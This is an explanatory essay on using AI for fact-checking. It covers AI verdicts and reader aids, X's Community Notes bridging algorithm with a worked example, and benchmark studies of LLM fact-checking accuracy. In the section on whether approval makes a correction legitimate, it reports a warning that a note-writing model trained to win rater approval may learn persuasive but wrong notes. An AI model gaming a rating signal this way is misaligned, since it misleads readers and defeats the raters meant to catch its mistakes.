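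Running the system again may not expose the error either. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false claims that misrepresented scientific studies. With detailed instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same verdict on all three runs for every claim. Even in its best setting, it called only 45% of the claims incorrect. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a consistent answer is correct.

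One reply is that a platform can correct a central mistake for everyone at once, but nobody will track down thousands of separate mistakes. Another is that reader aids have the same problem if one system chooses the evidence. If that system misses the office trial, every reader misses it and nobody can see the gap, whereas a wrong verdict at least gives an expert a specific claim to contradict.

### Practice in checking

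People who are given a verdict don't have to check the claim themselves, and their ability to check claims fades without practice. They will still need that ability in the first hour of a rumour, or when a relative forwards something in a private message that no platform has checked. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite concerns that people who rely on LLMs may lose professional skills and the habit of critical thinking. Experiments are needed to measure how far this happens.

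A box of sources can't improve readers' judgment if they scroll past it, and people may not welcome an aid that demands more of them. Miller discusses experiments in which designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked those designs least. People also leave plenty of checking to others without obvious harm, as most patients do with the safety of their medicines.

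The argument is stronger against verdicts given without explanation than against AI verdicts in general. Caulfield's agent traced the picture to an earlier post and compared dates, and a reader could learn both techniques from a short account of how the agent reached its conclusion. If a platform mainly wants to build readers' skill, though, lessons would probably work better than anything it could fit beneath a post.

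### Companies as judges

Anyone who rules on public disputes should be independent of the parties and answerable to the public, and platforms are neither. They earn money from attention to the posts they would be judging, and their owners take sides, as Musk did when he amplified the ballot rumour on X. On this view, a company should not rule on such a claim even if its software is very accurate.

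Academic work offers little guidance on who should be in control. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that only about 10% of papers with a clear intended use, and about 3% of those with a vague one, discussed who would own the software. Goldman wanted good reason to think that whoever controls the information is an expert. But Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, observes that philosophers have done surprisingly little work on who may interfere.

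Castro and colleagues would judge Facebook's actions by asking whether anyone affected could reasonably reject them. In 2012 Facebook filtered emotional content out of the feeds of 689,003 users to see how they reacted. This fails the test because Facebook used people without their permission and without a weighty reason. In 2019 it began demoting websites that got a lot of traffic from Facebook and little from anywhere else, a sign of low-quality content. They argue that this passes because users could still post and follow whatever they liked, and fewer would see harmful falsehoods, such as those about vaccines.

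This is a good answer to the claim that companies must never intervene. But the 2019 measure compared traffic and didn't rule on any particular claim, so it is weaker evidence about verdicts. Someone whose accurate post is labeled "false" can reasonably object, especially if the company that labeled it gains from the dispute. A company might let outsiders supply the verdicts, or let users choose among them, but it will still have some influence as long as it ranks the posts.

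### Choosing the evidence is a judgment too

During the 2020 American election, Twitter used two kinds of label. It labeled some posts as disputed and possibly misleading. *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media* describes other labels that read "Learn more about US 2020 Election security efforts" and linked to a page on Twitter. The second kind gave no verdict, but Twitter still chose which posts got the link and what was on the linked page.

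Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that even credible evidence can mislead in at least three ways. If a system presents one source as the most relevant, users may agree with it because the system put it first. If it presents many documents, users may be swayed by the number, even though all of them may repeat a single source. Prejudiced readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true fact, as in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the paper's example, where white characters treat a black man's running as a sign of guilt.

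Choosing which evidence to show can change what readers conclude. If the syrup table left out the office trial, the same layout would make the syrup look effective. Even listing the possible answers takes judgment, as when Miller's software cuts seven skin conditions to three.

Defenders of reader aids can reply that a system that gives verdicts also has to choose evidence, and that reader aids at least leave the conclusion to readers and show them the evidence so they can dispute it. This advantage depends on readers being able to find what the system left out. A platform could test how much the choice of evidence matters by having two systems select evidence on the same claims and comparing what readers conclude. If the conclusions differ sharply, the choice of evidence is influencing what readers believe, much as a verdict would.

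### Designs for reader aids

Some false posts cite a real study and misreport it. Ghafoor and colleagues propose showing where the reasoning goes wrong by breaking an explanation into a chain: what the study examined, what it found, how the claim departs from that, and the name of the fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. The public could use the chain to see where a claim misrepresents its source. They recommend such systems as "explanation aids rather than standalone arbiters", since it often takes an expert to tell whether an explanation is sound. This caution is sensible, but it limits what ordinary readers can do with the tool. They also build the chains only from explanations that have already called a claim incorrect, so the result is closer to an explained verdict than to a tool that helps readers judge for themselves.

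A tool could instead show a speaker's record. The Liar dataset already includes speakers' histories with their statements. A politician's long list of false statements is useful, but its length depends partly on which statements fact-checkers chose to examine. The list also doesn't show whether the politician's next claim is true, because people with poor records sometimes tell the truth.

Warren and colleagues tested a compromise, a screen that showed an AI's verdict on a claim, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that people could open. One version also explained the uncertainty by pointing out where the documents agreed or conflicted. The 208 participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful part. In early trials without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and set a limit of five minutes per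 claim, which is still longer than most people spend on a post.

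## The case for AI drafts that people must approve

If AI only helps readers decide, each reader must weigh the evidence alone, and few people scrolling through a feed have time for that. With human approval, AI researches the post and writes a correction, and a smaller group of people who have agreed to weigh the evidence decides whether to publish it. Supporters hope to keep most of AI's speed without letting the AI, or the company that owns it, make the final decision about what is true.

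### Who approves the draft

The simplest arrangement is for a specialist to approve every AI draft before it goes out. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, still does this with her AI note writer because the software is "sometimes a bit janky". One draft dealt with a false rumour that the politician James Talarico was in a mental institution.

A specialist can check a draft against its sources and catch misreadings. Somebody is also accountable if the correction is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm. But one person can read only so many drafts in a day, and people who distrust fact-checkers have no reason to trust one who uses an AI assistant.

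DiResta's drafts then go to the users who rate Community Notes, so they need two approvals. Other AI note writers submit straight to the raters. *World's First AI Community Note*, a post by nathanpmyoung, describes one of the earliest, which wrote the first AI note that X displayed. Once enough users had requested a note on a post, the search model Perplexity Sonar Pro looked for evidence and summarised it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a note from the summary, then read the linked page to check that it supported the note. Filters removed notes on sarcastic posts and notes that mostly agreed with the post, and human raters voted on the rest.

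Those models are old now, but their instructions are still interesting. The bot tended to say that something hadn't happened after seeing only a few search results, so its makers told it to report what its source did show. One example uses the 2025 rumours that President Trump had died. The bad note calls the rumours false, while the good one says that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters. Raters can check that sentence in a minute, and it leaves the conclusion to the reader. People can approve either kind of note, so requiring human approval doesn't determine whether the public gets a verdict or a reader aid.

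X also uses the ratings to decide how many notes each AI writer may submit. Miller and colleagues explain that a new writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, including a check that at least 95% of its links work. Its daily allowance then depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. A writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500, the maximum. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to submit a note for rating.

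Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts at a contributor's request, let contributors influence the wording as well. They rate the draft or suggest changes, and the system then decides whether a new version would be a meaningful improvement, according to Engadget. At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could request these notes. Revision could save a sound correction that half the raters would otherwise reject over one sarcastic word. But the software decides which suggestions to adopt, and contributors who approved the first version haven't approved the revised one unless they come back and read it.

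### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

AI notes on X go through the same bridging algorithm as human ones. Before 28 February 2022, the system simply counted votes, and a note needed at least 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". If most of the people who rated a note belonged to one political camp, that camp could publish it without anyone else's agreement. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which they built at Twitter. It predicts every rating with one formula:

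predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The parts of the formula are as follows.

- μ is the overall average, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater term. It is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a harsh one.
- i_n is the note term, the helpfulness that remains after the formula has allowed for everything else. This is the note's score.
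- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without being told how they vote. Meta gives an example for its own version. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football videos helpful, while Maria rates all five not helpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. If all three later rate the same note helpful, Maria's agreement with the other two is surprising. On X, the inferred viewpoints closely follow the political divide between left and right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

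The software has to find all these numbers at once. It looks for the set that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

with the penalties covering every rater and every note. The first part rewards accurate predictions, and the penalties discourage large numbers. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, which is why the note term measures agreement across viewpoints. Suppose that left-leaning raters love a note and right-leaning raters hate it. A high note term would explain the love, but it would wrongly predict that the right loves the note too. A viewpoint factor explains both reactions and costs less. Only if both sides like the note does viewpoint fail to explain the ratings, and then the note term has to rise.

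X publishes a note if its score reaches 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. The 0.40 threshold dates from 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, November 2026) still gives it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that the note's viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note can't be too partisan, however well it scores.

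The software runs the calculation twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with contributors whose own notes did badly. The second run uses only those who remain. In the 2022 data, this removed roughly half of the raters.

### Two notes and four raters

Suppose the software has learned from thousands of earlier ratings that the overall average is 0.3. Ann, Ben and Cleo have a viewpoint factor of +1 and Dev has −1. None of them is unusually lenient or harsh, so their rater terms are zero. They rate two notes.

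| | Ann (+1) | Ben (+1) | Cleo (+1) | Dev (−1) | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.50 | 0.19 |
| Note B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.43 |

Note A is more popular, but only Note B reaches 0.40. The reason is easier to see without the penalties. A note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of +0.5 then fit Note A's ratings exactly, since the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for Ann, Ben and Cleo, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for Dev. Note B's ratings are fitted exactly by a note term of 0.45 and a viewpoint of −0.25, which give 0.5 for the first three raters and 1 for Dev. The penalties reduce the note terms slightly, to the figures in the table.

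Without the viewpoint factors, Note A would have scored 0.43 and Note B 0.31, so X would have published A instead. In this example, Dev's rating counts as much as the other three combined. That is sensible if A was a partisan jab, but if A simply stated a fact Dev didn't want to hear, readers have lost the better note.

Four ratings would not be enough on X. The 2022 rules required five, and Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at 10. The penalty on the note term also holds back notes with few ratings, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows. The overall average, the rater term and the viewpoint product are subtracted from each rating. With the viewpoint factors fixed, the note term is the sum of these adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus the penalty. The penalty is constant, so it matters less as ratings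 come in. The published penalty is 0.15, but a penalty of 1 makes the effect easier to see. With that penalty, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.45 would score 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.38 after five ratings and 4.5 ÷ 11 = 0.41 after ten. Raters like the note equally in both cases, but only the second score is high enough. Wojcik and colleagues accepted such delays because they were more worried about showing bad notes than about missing good ones.

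A single viewpoint number is a crude description of a person. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses only one, to avoid fitting the model to noise, and in 2022 a second number barely improved the predictions. One number may be enough for American party politics, but a dispute between cyclists and drivers needn't follow party lines, and the algorithm could then count agreement among cyclists of both parties as agreement between cyclists and drivers. A group of new accounts could also exploit the model. Goyal and colleagues note that it treats raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings, and a neutral rater's opinion has the most effect on the note term.

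There is decent evidence that bridging finds notes with wider appeal. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that Democrats rated notes chosen by bridging about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points more. The evidence that the notes are better in other ways is weaker. Bertani and colleagues asked 10 independent evaluators to judge 160 notes from before and after the switch to bridging. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new algorithm also reached a decision on a smaller share of notes. After the switch, raters divided less neatly into two camps but became more negative about one another's notes.

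### Whether approval makes a correction legitimate

An accurate correction can still seem like an imposition, because somebody has attached it to another person's post. Social media companies have interests in the disputes they would be judging, many people distrust professional fact-checkers, and nobody has given a language model any authority over public debate. Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group of academics and three members of X's Community Notes team, address this problem in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They propose that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them.

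Supporters argue that trust in a note comes from the people who evaluate it, whoever drafted it. A conservative who sees a note under a conservative politician's post can infer that some raters who usually side with conservatives found it helpful. A company's label or a chatbot's answer doesn't give readers that information. If this is right, replacing a human writer with an AI does not make the note less legitimate, just as a petition's force comes from its signatures and not from whoever typed it. X also publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check the result.

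The argument moves rather quickly from trust to legitimacy. Surveys can measure whether people trust notes. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey of April 2022, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, a respectable but uneven result. Whether the raters have any right to decide is a moral question, and their claim is weaker than the word "community" suggests. They are unelected volunteers, and the algorithm discards ratings from those who disagree too often with its provisional results.

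Meta and X also keep some control over the process. Each company chooses the scoring rules on its platform, although Meta says that the community, not Meta, decides what people write and rate. X also runs the busiest AI writer. Miller and colleagues reply that this writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as everyone else's. That fairly answers a charge of cheating, but X can still change the limits, or the threshold, for everybody.

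A harder problem is that raters approve notes for being helpful, which isn't the same as being true. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a model trained to get high ratings may learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and to collect impressive evidence for almost any claim. Yet they also propose a form of training that could make this more likely. A second model would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a draft and estimate its note term, and the AI writer would be rewarded for raising that estimate. The writer would then be trained on the same test that is supposed to catch its mistakes, and accuracy would improve its score only when raters could tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones. X has already gone some way in this direction, since one of the models behind its own AI writer has had extra training on Community Notes data.

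Li and colleagues suggest giving the raters AI help too. One model would argue against a note by looking for misused sources and counter-evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would judge between them. This could expose errors that a busy volunteer would miss. But AI would then have shaped both the note and the rater's opinion of it, which would make it harder to say that the judgment belongs to the raters.

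Li and colleagues also warn that AI could produce more notes than people have time to rate, or discourage the human writers who know most about breaking news and obscure subjects. One remedy is to reuse an approved note on similar posts. But approval for one post doesn't automatically extend to another, even if both show the same screenshot, and Li and colleagues accept that matching notes to the wrong posts could damage trust.

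DiResta supports Community Notes because a correction from fellow users can persuade people who dismiss official ones. But she also notes that on intensely partisan subjects, well-supported corrections often fail to appear, as with the rumour about Spencer Pratt. The legitimacy argument explains why a note that wins approval from both sides deserves readers' attention, but not why one side should be able to keep a false post uncorrected by withholding its approval.

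### Collecting human and AI judgments separately

In all these arrangements, the person sees the AI's work before deciding. That can distort the decision, since people accept some bad advice and ignore a lot of good advice. Berger and colleagues tested an alternative they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

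Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. In another 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI. The total is 82.6%, which is better than either the people or the AI alone.

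Berger and colleagues tested this on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, from tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. They paired up people who had answered without AI, calculated what each pair would have decided together with the AI, and compared this with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. Combining the separate judgments was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

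Most of the gain arose because people are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and the person had first thought otherwise, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person judging independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But the second person made more mistakes when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. If human and AI mistakes were unrelated, the second person would do equally well in both situations, so evidently some cases mislead both people and AI.

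Overall, the separate method was about 10 points better when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. If those gaps held elsewhere, the method would be better on average wherever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. But the separate method may make things worse on a fresh rumour that has misled the AI, so a platform would still need to know which kind of claim it was dealing with.

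A fact-checking organisation could adopt the method by asking a journalist to record a view of the claim before opening the AI's draft, and sending any disagreement between the two to a senior colleague. Berger and colleagues found that 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person. The larger drawback is that the first journalist has to investigate without the AI's research, which loses much of the time the draft was meant to save.

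Community Notes could try a simpler version by asking raters whether a post is misleading before showing them the note. But most raters would then answer from instinct, and the method needs people who are reasonably good at the task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, which unaided people got right only 51% of the time, the method did worse than some versions of the AI's advice with an explanation.

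## Which claims AI can judge and how often it is right

Verdicts, evidence displays and drafts for approval all depend on how often the AI is right, which varies greatly with the kind of claim. Some claims have no correct verdict yet, whether a person or an AI checks them.

### What a verdict requires

To call a claim true or false, a checker has to know exactly what the claim asserts, the date on which it is supposed to hold and which sources count as evidence. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese test around these requirements. They had LLMs answer 85 questions about misleading posts and split the answers into 1,913 single claims. One false claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money.

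The date matters because 46% of the questions, such as whether a headset has a particular app, have answers that could change. As evidence, the researchers accepted only pages from 1,397 web domains, mostly government, company and news sites. Three professional annotators then judged each claim, with about nine pages to consult. More than a third of the claims still got no true-or-false verdict, because the annotators couldn't settle 29% and another 9% were opinions or other statements that no evidence could settle.

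In *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, Chandrasekar (2025) asked seven chatbots to judge whether each of ten news photographs was real and to identify its location, date and source. A model that checks only whether a photograph is real will miss a false caption on a genuine one.

### Six kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | What a careful checker could say |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money." | False |
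| Breaking news | "This photograph shows Senator Mitch McConnell on life support." | Unverified at first, fake once somebody finds the watermark |
| Prediction | "Japan will abolish its ¥1.1 million gift tax exemption in 2024." | Beforehand, only whether the government has announced it |
| Contested science | "A daily glass of wine is good for the heart." | The studies conflict |
| Satire | "Kim Jong-un is the sexiest man alive." | A joke, if the reader can see where it came from |
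| Accurate but misleading | "A healthy doctor died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine." | True as written |

A photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell went viral in early July 2026. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) recounts that detection tools eventually found an invisible watermark from an AI generator in it. A few days later, the senator's office released an authentic photograph to end the speculation. An AI checker that relied only on the statement "the McConnell picture is fake" could then have flagged the authentic one.

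Checkers can often verify part of a prediction. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could confirm that nobody had announced the end of the gift tax exemption, but they couldn't know what the government would do later. When the science is contested, a checker can describe the dispute accurately without resolving it. For example, it can report that many studies have found less heart disease among moderate drinkers, but that later genetic research has cast doubt on whether drinking is the reason.

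Satire can mislead readers who don't recognise it. In 2012 the American humour site The Onion named Kim Jong Un the sexiest man alive, and the website of China's *People's Daily* reported it as news. A "false" label would be useful on the *People's Daily* report but silly on the Onion article. To tell them apart, software has to know who posted the words and whether readers are taking them seriously.

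### Accurate but misleading posts

The last row of the table is the hardest case for anyone who hopes better verdicts will solve the problem. The headline about the doctor, from a January 2021 *Chicago Tribune* story, was accurate. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how much such stories mattered.

They ran experiments in which people read vaccine headlines and said how likely they were to get vaccinated. From the results they predicted the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines, and multiplied each effect by the number of times American Facebook users had seen the link in the first three months of 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated more per view. But they received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of all views of vaccine links,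 while the *Tribune* story alone received more than 50 million.

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that links flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. An AI that instantly matched every fact-checker's "false" rating would have missed nearly all of the combined effect.

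The comparison has weaknesses. What people say after reading a headline isn't the same as whether they get vaccinated. The data covered only links, so it missed memes and uploaded videos. The flagged links may also have had few views partly because Facebook cut their reach. These problems could shrink the gap a good deal, but they would have to be very large to reverse it.

An AI could easily write a note to help readers put this story in context. In an ordinary fortnight before the pandemic, more than 300 of every million Americans died. Several million had received a first dose by the time the story ran, so some were bound to die soon afterwards whatever the vaccine did. The note wouldn't establish what killed this doctor, which officials were still investigating, but it would explain why one death soon after a dose is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it.

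Deciding when to add the note is harder. If a platform attaches context to accurate stories because they discourage vaccination, it is judging them by their effects rather than their truth. People also have a legitimate interest in reports of rare side effects. A rule that applied to any story about a single death, whichever side the story helped, would be easier to defend.

### Fact-checkers as the standard

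Most tests of AI count an answer as right if it matches a professional fact-checker's, so any fault in the fact-checking carries over to the test. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) argues that fact-checkers treat political disputes as if the facts were unambiguous, choose claims without any systematic method, and rate predictions and claims about causes that the available facts can't settle. For example, a journalist checking the claim that a tax cut created two million jobs can look up how many jobs there were before and after the cut, but not how many there would have been without it.

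Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that flaws in some fact-checks don't discredit all of them, and that the leading American fact-checkers largely agree when they examine the same claim. Uscinski answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because people with similar habits can make the same mistake.

The critique is strong for claims about causes and predictions, but weak for claims about whether a photograph came from an image generator. The complaint about selection applies fully to AI tests, because fact-checkers pick claims that are interesting, checkable and often already suspect. A model's score on those claims may be a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary posts.

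### The PolitiFact study

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated since 2007. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest dated from early 2025. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" through "Half true" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it had too little information.

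The researchers scored the models by a measure called macro F1. Suppose PolitiFact rated 10 claims "Half true", and a model gave that rating to 20 claims, including 8 of the 10. The model found 80% of the half-true claims, but only 40% of its "Half true" ratings were right. F1 combines the two figures by doubling their product and dividing by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53

Macro F1 averages this score over all six ratings, weighting each equally. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the most common rating scores badly because it gets zero for the other five.

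Standard models with no help scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. These scores are poor, but the scale also gives no credit for near misses. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" scores no better than one that answers "True". DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work by Hoes and colleagues, in which the much older GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were "true" and "false".

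AI chatbots scored much higher at fact-checking when researchers gave them summaries of fact-checks, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The best score was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

1. An LLM summarised more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of each summary.
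2. For each test claim, software retrieved the three, six or nine summaries that most resembled it.
3. The model read the summaries and chose a rating.

The model was given the official answer 96% to 98% of the time, because the summaries it received included the article about the claim being tested. Picking the right summary out of nine takes some skill, but for at least half the claims it was listed first, and a program without an LLM could have copied the verdict from there.

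DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by their reasoning. The study supports this for claims that somebody has already checked, such as an old rumour that is recirculating, but it can't show how much good evidence would help with a claim that nobody has rated. Repeating the test without the matching summary would give a better idea of that.

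Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but 46% of that model's answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article on the claim, so it was often looking up PolitiFact's verdict. Google's models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news.

### Newer tests

Researchers have since tested newer models under different conditions. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for claims that would be new to the models. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used scientific claims with the evidence attached. Ghafoor and colleagues' study of misreported research, Niwa and colleagues' Japanese test and Full Fact's chatbot trial cover other conditions. The results in the table use different measures, so they don't rank the models.

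| Test | Were the claims new to the models? | Could the models search? | Who set the right answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes, after screening | Yes | Professional fact-checkers | 49% to 64% right |
| Niwa and colleagues | Mostly not | No, they received web pages | Three professional annotators | Macro F1 of about 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Bao and colleagues | The altered evidence probably was | No, they received a table or figure | The organisers, who altered the evidence | Both versions of a pair right 70% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 74% for Claude Fable 5 |
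| Ghafoor and colleagues | Mostly not | No, they received the study | Expert reviewers at Health Feedback | GPT-5 caught 75% of false claims, Claude Opus 4.7 45% |
| Full Fact | Yes | Some evidently could | Full Fact | 39 major errors, out of an unknown number of answers |

**New claims.** He and colleagues collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. Some recent claims weren't new. One post said an English town had cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which was true but had happened in 2022. Another said Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. No model could have been trained on that claim beforehand, but any model with his date of birth and the minimum age for senators could work out that he would be too young.

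To find supposedly new claims that a model already had information about, the researchers had each model write a fact-check from memory and compared its evidence with the evidence in the human fact-check. The evidence closely matched for 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged 71% of these claims correctly, compared with 61% of the rest.

Only 154 claims were new to all six models by every measure. The models could search the web and had to label each of these claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". The most accurate model was right 64% of the time. Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of the 154, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 68% of the time, more often than any model. Such a program would be useless because it can't distinguish between claims, so macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, is a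 better measure here. The program would have scored 0.27 on macro F1, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.56.

These are weak results for models that were current less than a year ago. Models could score higher with more research, because each search returned only three pages, and an agent like Caulfield's can keep investigating for several minutes. But the study doesn't rule out that the searches turned up the fact-checkers' own articles. If they did, even these scores overstate the models' ability to judge claims.

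Models do much better when someone has already found the evidence, though the size of the improvement depends on the question. In the contest that Bao and colleagues entered, each claim came from a scientific paper and was paired with either the paper's original table or figure or a slightly altered copy that no longer supported the claim. When shown both versions and asked which one supported the claim, GPT-5.5 was right 97.4% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 97.7% of the time.

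The models then judged each version without seeing the other. GPT-5.5 got both versions right for only 70% of claims, and Claude Fable 5 for 74%. The team's official scores on this task were about 98%, but to reach them it relied on the fact that most claims came in pairs, one true and one false. When its models gave both versions the same label, the software could rank the two and label the higher-ranked one "supported".

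A platform can't compare a misleading chart with the honest original, because the two don't arrive together. The scores from separate judgments are therefore more relevant. Bao and colleagues fairly object that these scores understate the models' ability, since some alterations leave no trace. If somebody swaps two names in a chart's legend, the new chart is still consistent, so a checker has to find the source to detect the change. In one case, a model found a mismatch by comparing the image of a table, which showed 80.52%, with the paper's text, which gave 85.52%.

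AI can misjudge a claim even when it has the source. Ghafoor and colleagues tested models on 84 false health claims. GPT-5 called 75% of them incorrect when given the full study behind each claim, and 85% when given no study. Claude Opus 4.7 called 45% incorrect with the study and 77% without it. The models may have remembered famous health rumours, or a real study on the same subject may have made a false claim look respectable. The prompt's wording also mattered. With the study and a shorter prompt, GPT-5 called only 33% incorrect. Because every claim was false, a model that distrusted everything would have scored 100%.

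Ghafoor and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those of the experts. Only 19% of GPT-5's separate lines of reasoning matched an expert's, but the researchers accepted 82% as either matching or valid in their own right. For one claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, both the expert and the model objected to a hasty generalisation, and the model added that the claim left out relevant evidence. The 82% figure deserves some caution because the three models under test also served as judges and a single author did the human checks.

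Models may also add things their sources don't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which models summarised documents they were given. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models are evidently not always better at keeping to a source.

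An AI's overall score can also be higher than its accuracy on the claims readers care about. Someone who asks whether an ambulance is free, for example, gets little help from a correct verdict on hospital fees. In Niwa and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 77% of background claims but only 67% of claims that directly answered the question.

**Breaking news.** A model that accepts only claims backed by evidence will rarely approve a lie, but it will also reject true reports that nobody has confirmed. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) shows this with claims about invented people, which no model could have seen before. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a trusted source for only half of the people. It approved about 2 of 170 lies but rejected about 198 of 390 true claims, almost exactly those without a source. That caution is sensible when deciding what to believe, but a platform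 that labeled every rejected claim "false" would mislabel about half of the true ones.

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several chatbots a neutral question about a real claim just before publishing each fact-check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. About four in five of the errors before publication involved a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted as real an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok said that a fire in Glasgow was an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

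The models' answers often improved after publication. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, but two Gemini models still labelled a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok dropped an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then answered that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact didn't report how many answers it collected, so nobody can work out an error rate from the 39. The companies raised other objections. OpenAI said Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts rather than the images and videos. The second objection is a good one, because a model that can't open an image or video may be guessing, whereas a platform checking its own posts would have the file.

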